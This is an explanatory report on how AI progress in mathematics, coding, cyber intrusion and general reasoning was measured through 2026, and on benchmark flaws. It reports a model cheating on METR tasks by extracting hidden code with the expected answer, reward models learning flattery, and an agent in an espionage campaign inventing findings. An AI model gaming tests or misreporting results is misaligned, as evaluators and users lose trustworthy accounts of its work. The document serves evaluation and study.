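Mathematical olympiads require full proofs, so a guessed final answer earns almost no points. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reported that most leading models scored below 5% on that year's American olympiad. Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's 2024 system needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and spent up to three days on some of them. The 2025 models read the problems in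 English and finished within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours per session.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. It launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, of which the best model solved two or three. Epoch published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all but one in September, and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets, but Astra would still have solved 42 of 50, or 84%, if it had failed on seven extra problems, so the change of set can't explain much of the rise.

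### Training on answers that a computer can check

Much of the progress since 2024 comes from reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in unusual detail. The company started with a model that had only been through pre-training and gave it mathematics and programming problems. The model made several attempts at each problem, and a simple program checked the final answers against the correct one. Nobody showed the model how to solve the problems, yet its score on a recent AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

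The central calculation is simple:

adjustment for an attempt = its score − the average score of all attempts at that problem

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25. DeepSeek also divides these values by a measure of how much the scores vary. The algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

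This works well in mathematics because the automatic check is rarely wrong. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess almost never succeeds. For an essay, developers usually train a second model to predict what human raters would like, and the first model can learn to get high scores through length or flattery. Other kinds of work are even harder to evaluate. A lawyer may not learn whether a strategy succeeded until two years later, and the outcome may have depended on the judge or the opponent rather than the strategy.

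A model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning, and the simple program would still reward it. Formal proofs reduce this problem because a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad system learned partly by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language made for such checking.

Mathematics scores have therefore risen rapidly partly because mathematics is easy to mark, so the rise is a poor guide to how fast models are improving at work with no clear right answer.

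### Altered problems, leaked questions and wrong answers

One way sceptics test whether a high score reflects mathematical skill is to alter the problems. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, although the strongest lost little. The researchers then added a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of those from the last day are slightly smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. The irrelevant sentences lowered the score of o1-preview, then OpenAI's best reasoning model, by about 17 percentage points, and that of the weakest models by up to 65.

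The Apple researchers took this as evidence that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning. But they didn't give the altered problems to people, and many schoolchildren would also have subtracted the kiwis. The models they tested are now two years old.

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote more than 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K to see how much leaked questions had raised scores. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models scored about the same on both. The concern with FrontierMath is that OpenAI had early access to the problems.

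Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Epoch's June 2026 revision, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the answer key usually make models look worse than they are. If 7 of the 50 answers in a key were wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would score 86%. A model could score 100% only by reproducing all seven errors, which would strongly suggest that it had seen the key.

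### What a Lean proof guarantees

An unsolved problem has no answer key to leak, but referees could need months to judge whether a solution is correct. AI systems now produce proofs much faster than people can read them.

Lean makes part of that work automatic. The author writes the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. If it accepts the proof, the theorem as written in the file follows from the axioms. This holds however long the proof is, and anyone with the files can repeat the check.

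Reviewers must separately check whether the theorem in the file is the famous one. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, they must also make sure that no step is unfinished and that nobody has added an extra assumption. Small differences in meaning can matter. In Lean's whole numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because negative numbers are not available there. A theorem that looks right can therefore be easier to prove than the one mathematicians care about, or be about something else.

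In November 2025, the AI system Aristotle produced a valid Lean proof of a problem by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online catalogue. The result caused confusion because the catalogue's wording made the problem easier than another version in Erdős's papers, which remained open.

### Erdős problems, fluids and prime numbers

Erdős left more than 1,000 problems of very uneven difficulty. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. GPT-5 had instead found existing solutions, which was useful because they were in papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of these problems, hadn't known about. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI systems had solved problem 728 more or less on their own and with a Lean proof, though similar results already existed. Epoch also has a set of open Erdős problems, but the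 October episode shows how hard it is to be sure that such problems are open.

In September 2026, OpenAI made a much larger claim, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use every day to describe how fluids such as water and air move. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, offering $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen. The company published a written proof and a Lean version.

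International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on a related problem. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, the equivalent of one agent working for about 100 years, and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean.

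NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct. Hindustan Times describes the result as a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. This would still answer the question as the Clay Institute posed it, because the institute's official description allows a smooth outside force in a proof of breakdown. The institute normally considers a prize only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

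In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. thezvi counts solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, at an average of about three hours of computing per question. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* notes that confirming the solutions could take some time. It is therefore safe to say that OpenAI solved a problem only if the manuscript has a Lean proof and someone has checked that the theorem in the file is the intended one.

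The most famous claim came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, predicts that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. Alpöge adapted a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof depends on a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, but he says he found a substitute. He also says that Claude worked out a crucial part of the argument and near the end "far outpaced me".

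Alpöge has published Lean files but no proof for people to read, because the machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. The archive contains about 175,000 files, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. An independent project began checking them on the day of the announcement, and its full check had not finished when the article appeared. To see whether the theorem is the right one, reviewers need to read only its statement and definitions, which are a small part of the files. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the New York Times he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved.

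### Which doubts survive a verified proof

If the theorem is new and the Lean check holds, doubts about leaked questions and faulty answer keys don't apply. Such a proof also answers the criticism in GSM-Symbolic better than another high score on word problems would, because a system that only repeated familiar patterns would be unlikely to complete a long, unfamiliar argument without an error.

How much credit the AI deserves is harder to settle. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Even a rumour helps a team choose which problem is worth 88 hours of 10,000 agents' time. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough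 amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI has denied all allegations about the proof's origins. Alpöge says he steered Claude towards the approach that worked.

Companies also choose which results to publish. If OpenAI tried all of the top 500 problems, its model failed to solve 82% of them. That would still be an astonishing record, but a list of solutions leaves out the failures.

Mathematicians often value a proof for the new ideas it gives them. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans", though he thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, complained of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and their profession. In early December, thezvi mentioned an OpenAI paper that may build new theory as well as solve a problem, but its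 critics dispute how much it draws on work it didn't cite.

A proof is also little evidence of whether the same system could run a clinic or a school. But it shows that the system can find things that generations of experts missed, which matters outside mathematics wherever people rely on experts not having found something.

### When security depends on an unsolved problem

The clearest case is encryption, which scrambles bank details, private messages and government files so that only someone with the right key can read them. Many systems rely on mathematical operations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover large enough primes from their product, or proved that none exists. People trust these systems mainly because many clever mathematicians have tried and failed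 to break them. A machine that finds mathematics those people missed weakens that reason for trust, even if it has not broken any encryption.

On 2 December 2026, three American agencies issued a joint statement on the subject: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA published it on its website. The statement calls advanced AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. Here the term covers the leading companies' latest models and doesn't mean that those models surpass people at everything.

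The agencies say AI companies have disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but they and the companies judge that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies also expect such capabilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile states (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). They advise industry and government to work together to "expeditiously upgrade our digital infrastructure and cybersecurity capabilities" (quoted in Engadget, *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*). The agencies don't name the affected systems, describe the discoveries, or set deadlines or technical requirements.

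The NSA issued a separate notice the same day with more specific advice, mainly for operators of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks. It told them to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Operators should isolate and monitor systems they can't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA used stronger language here, calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, endorsed the government's guidance.

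Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) see no evidence that AI has broken the encryption people use every day, although they too want businesses to upgrade quickly. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was more alarmed. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes him as saying, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal."

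The agencies' warning is weaker evidence than it would be from someone with no plan to promote, because they already wanted a faster upgrade because of quantum computers. President Trump had signed an order on it in June, and the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directed federal agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Officials with that goal might have welcomed any new reason for urgency. But officials who only wanted to frighten people would probably have left out the sentence saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

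The public has to take the weaknesses in encryption on trust, because the companies disclosed them privately and publishing them could help attackers. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can verify the theorem about prime numbers by testing Alpöge's files, but that theorem has no immediate practical use and is less urgent than the encryption finding.

Anthropic published related work earlier that week, but an American official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the government's warning concerned a different discovery. Anthropic's unreleased models had found a new theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The attack is far slower than existing methods on keys of the size people use, and Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest available. But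 the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), says the result lowers its long-term confidence in that branch of mathematics. The other three papers raised its confidence in a related branch. An organisation that upgrades now would therefore be wise to make sure it can replace the new encryption too.

The case for starting early doesn't depend on an attack being close, because spies can copy encrypted data today and read it once they find a way. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, put the resulting deadline into a short inequality. There is a problem if

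years the data must stay secret + years the upgrade takes > years until someone can break the old encryption

A hospital that must keep records private for 20 years and needs four years to upgrade is already late if the old encryption will fail within 24 years. An online shop that needs to protect a payment for a week only has to finish its upgrade a week before the encryption fails. AI discoveries shorten the time until the encryption fails by an unknown amount, while the upgrade still depends on budgets, suppliers and old equipment. WPXI quotes Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, who warns that quantum computers could arrive before officials' target of 2031.

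Upgrading is also unlikely to be wasted, since organisations would need it against quantum computers anyway. But it can't protect data that someone has already copied. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary (2026), the June order warns that foreign actors may already be collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The NSA's December notice states this as fact.

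## Coding: long tasks, real software work and computer intrusion

Spies who want to copy encrypted data often reach it through a mistake in a program. Language models have become good at finding and repairing such mistakes, which also makes them useful to intruders. Programming is also where researchers have worked hardest to measure how much a model can do on its own. A computer can check code by running tests, but tests guarantee less than a proof checked in Lean because they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

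### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

SWE-bench, a benchmark that academic researchers released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real software faults. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before developers fixed it, and must change the code to fix the fault. Some hidden tests, which fail on the old code, check that the fault is fixed, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

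At first, the best model solved about 2% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Some tasks were unfair or impossible, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The top score on this set rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so it rejected correct fixes that used any other name. Another task described one bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

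If nobody could solve those 82 problems fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the full set. The top score was already within three points of that.

The fixes had also leaked. SWE-bench uses public projects, so a model may have seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its chain of thought mentioned a setting that the task description left out but the project's release notes explained. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced details of some of the problems or their fixes. The company now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and less serious leaks.

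Faulty tests lower scores, while leaked fixes raise them. Neither is likely to explain most of the rise since 2023, but together they could easily have a larger effect than the few points that separate the leading models.

### Measuring a task by its length

A percentage also doesn't show how big a task a model can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model usually works several times faster than a person, so a model with a two-hour horizon usually spends much less than two hours on such tasks.

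The researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the length of the task:

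chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × d))

Here d is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the 50% horizon. It is zero at the horizon, where the formula gives 50%, positive for shorter tasks and negative for longer ones. The curve uses doublings on the assumption that going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from ten to twenty.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of 170 tasks. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

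Those two readings determine the slope. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a slope of about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

An eight-hour (480-minute) task is 0.73 doublings beyond the horizon. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.30, so the predicted success rate is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.30), or about 43%. Opus 4.5 should therefore have completed eight-hour tasks almost as often as five-hour ones. It could also fail at much shorter tasks, since the same curve predicts 99% success only on tasks of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

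Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which kind of task they had could rely on the model far more than if it had a 50% chance on every task.

### How fast the horizon has grown

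In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

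METR then put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 14.5 hours, and lowered this to about 12 after correcting a calculation error. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The growth rate depends on the starting date. In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A year's growth at these rates would raise Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to about 19, 37 or 92 hours. Forecasts that agents will soon take on month-long projects rely heavily on the fastest rate.

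The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. Growth since 2023 looked slower on the old set, with a doubling time of 165 days, because GPT-4's horizon was longer on that set and recent models' horizons were shorter. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

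ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in the human completion times could affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves more than twice as long or less than half as long. An untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the doubling time.

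*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether every doubling is equally hard for a model. Fithian analysed the same 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so the 89-day doubling time is probably due in part to progress through this easier range.

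Cheating by the latest models has also made time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates reliable, but other evidence led it to think the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

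Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model would do honest work. But it may underestimate what the model could do, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Someone worried about security may want to count cheating differently, because getting around a test's rules takes some of the same skill as breaking into a computer.

METR published its newest results in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at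 coding.

### What happens in real projects

People often cite the time-horizon chart to argue that AI will soon replace office workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart's tasks are unrealistic. METR says they are much "cleaner" than paid work, because each comes with full instructions and a clear test of success. METR also times people who are new to the task, so an employee who knew the code would often finish sooner. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

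*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's best-known experiment on real work, in which developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The developers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

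The confidence interval for the extra time ran from 2% to 40%, according to Domenic, a participant who worked on jsdom, a project that recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript. The trial was small, and its developers knew their projects unusually well, so AI could help them less. It also used tools from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown is out of date as a guide to current models. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

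METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though either result could be due to chance. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because more developers were refusing to take part if they sometimes had to work without AI. Others withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most, so the trial probably underestimates AI's benefit. METR (2026) also notes that many developers run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how much they get done.

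Surveys avoid this problem but depend on what people believe. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Developers in the 2025 trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by as much, the true range would be about 0.9 to 1.3. This is only a rough check because value is not the same as speed, but it shows that a large reported gain could be a small one or none.

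AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at employees' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures imply a 50% horizon of around two hours on real work, well below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

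In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for tasks at Google and, after some adjustments of his own, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the people METR times may take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows the work. Even a tenfold correction would leave the estimates about three to four times too long.

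Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the trend predicts. This is compatible with the rapid gains on longer tasks, because a model can start to succeed at many hard jobs while still failing at some easy ones. An employer who has to check every result will care more about the failures on easy jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two leaders on its index of AI capabilities, on its own staff's tasks, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

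The rewrite of Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript software, shows what agents can do under favorable conditions. In 2026, Bun's developers used Claude agents to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Programmers have traditionally avoided such rewrites because they take so long and add nothing users can see.

Porting suits agents unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, its tests can check each part, and many agents can work on different files at the same time. By METR's definition, work that people could easily split into independent pieces doesn't count as one long task, so the port is weaker evidence of a long time horizon than its size suggests. Anthropic also owns Bun, which gave it a reason to want an impressive result. Still, many organisations depend on old software that they would like to move to a newer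 language. The port suggests that doing so could become much cheaper for those with good tests, though people would still have to maintain the new code.

### The same skill in an intruder's hands

A programmer repairing a fault reads unfamiliar code, works out where it goes wrong, tries something and learns from the error message. An intruder does much the same, but uses the fault to get in. Developers therefore can't easily train a model to repair faults without also making it better at exploiting them. The programmer and the intruder can also both tell quickly whether an attempt has worked.

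The UK AI Security Institute tests how well models can break into computer systems by having them carry out a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take an expert well over ten hours. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged nearly ten with the same amount of computing power, and 16 when the institute allowed it more.

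Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack in April 2026. It succeeded in three out of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May, a newer version of the model succeeded in six out of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance. A small gain in reliability could also explain it, because errors compound. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, raising the success rate per step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough.

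The simulation is easier than most real attacks. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute also gives the model access to the network and tells it to attack. A completed run therefore shows that a model could take over a small, poorly defended network once inside. It does not show that the model could do the same to a bank whose security staff were watching, though many real organisations have defences closer to the simulation's than to the bank's.

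People have already used agents in real attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

That November, Anthropic gave details of the espionage campaign that Bengio cited. The hackers, whom the company confidently linked to the Chinese state, tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in for a handful of important decisions. The AI exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to confirm its account.

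In February 2026, Amazon described a campaign by Russian-speaking attackers who seemed to have limited technical skill. With the help of commercial AI tools, they broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. When they met better defences, they usually moved on to easier targets.

These cases are stronger evidence of danger than the simulation, because the victims were real organisations. They don't show how common such attacks are. AI companies can see what customers do with their models, but not what someone does with an openly published model on a private computer. It is also hard to know how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. The Amazon case is the most informative here, because the attackers had little skill and would have struggled to work on that scale without AI.

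### What coding skill predicts

Coding results are a good guide to how quickly models are improving at other work that a computer can check. METR compared nine benchmarks in fields including science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found that time horizons grew at broadly similar rates but differed widely in length. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all the tasks that people pay for. For example, a model with a 16-hour horizon in coding would have a horizon of less than ten minutes in a kind of work where it was a hundred times shorter.

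They are a much poorer guide to judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a job its own researchers do, and Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a co-founder of STABL, wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. This matters to any company that wants to replace its programmers, because much of their work is deciding what to build and whether it is good enough. The studies of software firms showed that the amount of software released doesn't grow as much as the amount of code written.

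An intruder needs less of this judgement, because someone else has already built the software and the goal is often simple. Rising coding scores are therefore a better warning of computer attacks than of mass unemployment among programmers, and results from simulated attacks are a more direct warning still. The damage also depends on defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair faults first. But a repair helps only once an organisation installs it, and the attackers in the Amazon case found hundreds of devices whose owners had neglected much simpler precautions.

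## Whether the separate skills add up to general competence

A language model that can discover new mathematics and take over a simulated network may still fail at a week of ordinary office work. Developers may add the missing skills one by one until models are generally competent, or important gaps may remain. Researchers have tried to find out which is more likely by giving models unfamiliar puzzles, comparing them with people on each ability, and assigning them whole jobs.

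### Learning from a few examples

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can give a system skill through enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. If a person learns a card game from 50 hands and a program needs five million to play equally well, the person is far more intelligent by this definition, provided both started with the same knowledge.

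A fair test therefore has to use new tasks and control for prior knowledge. The ARC puzzles assume only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as counting and simple geometry. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format, but its puzzles are harder and less open to brute-force search.

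ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, because each action is a piece of experience.

| Test | Earlier score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
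| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | under 10% (best model at launch) | about 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026); 95% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), standard scaffolding | 0.5% (best model at launch, March) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September); 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November) |

Models that score well on the older puzzles can still do badly at the games in ARC-AGI-3. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 3.3% on ARC-AGI-3. Grok 4.7 scores 90.2%, 61.4% and 10.1% on the same tests. If ARC-AGI-1 had measured a general ability to learn, these models should have done much better on ARC-AGI-3.

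*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, expresses doubt that anyone can measure generalisation at all. *PotARCin* (2026) takes a more practical approach. It uses ARC-AGI-1, which the top models have nearly saturated, to examine whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases, as a person who understood the puzzle could.

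### Two scores on the same day

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much an apparent lack of intelligence can depend on memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning setting with the standard scaffolding, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% with scaffolding that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories so that it could reuse earlier work. With this second scaffolding, it scored 99.9% at a lower reasoning setting.

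OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. Its report *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffolding discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. This is like taking over a different person's chess game at every move, with only the previous players' brief notes to go on. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

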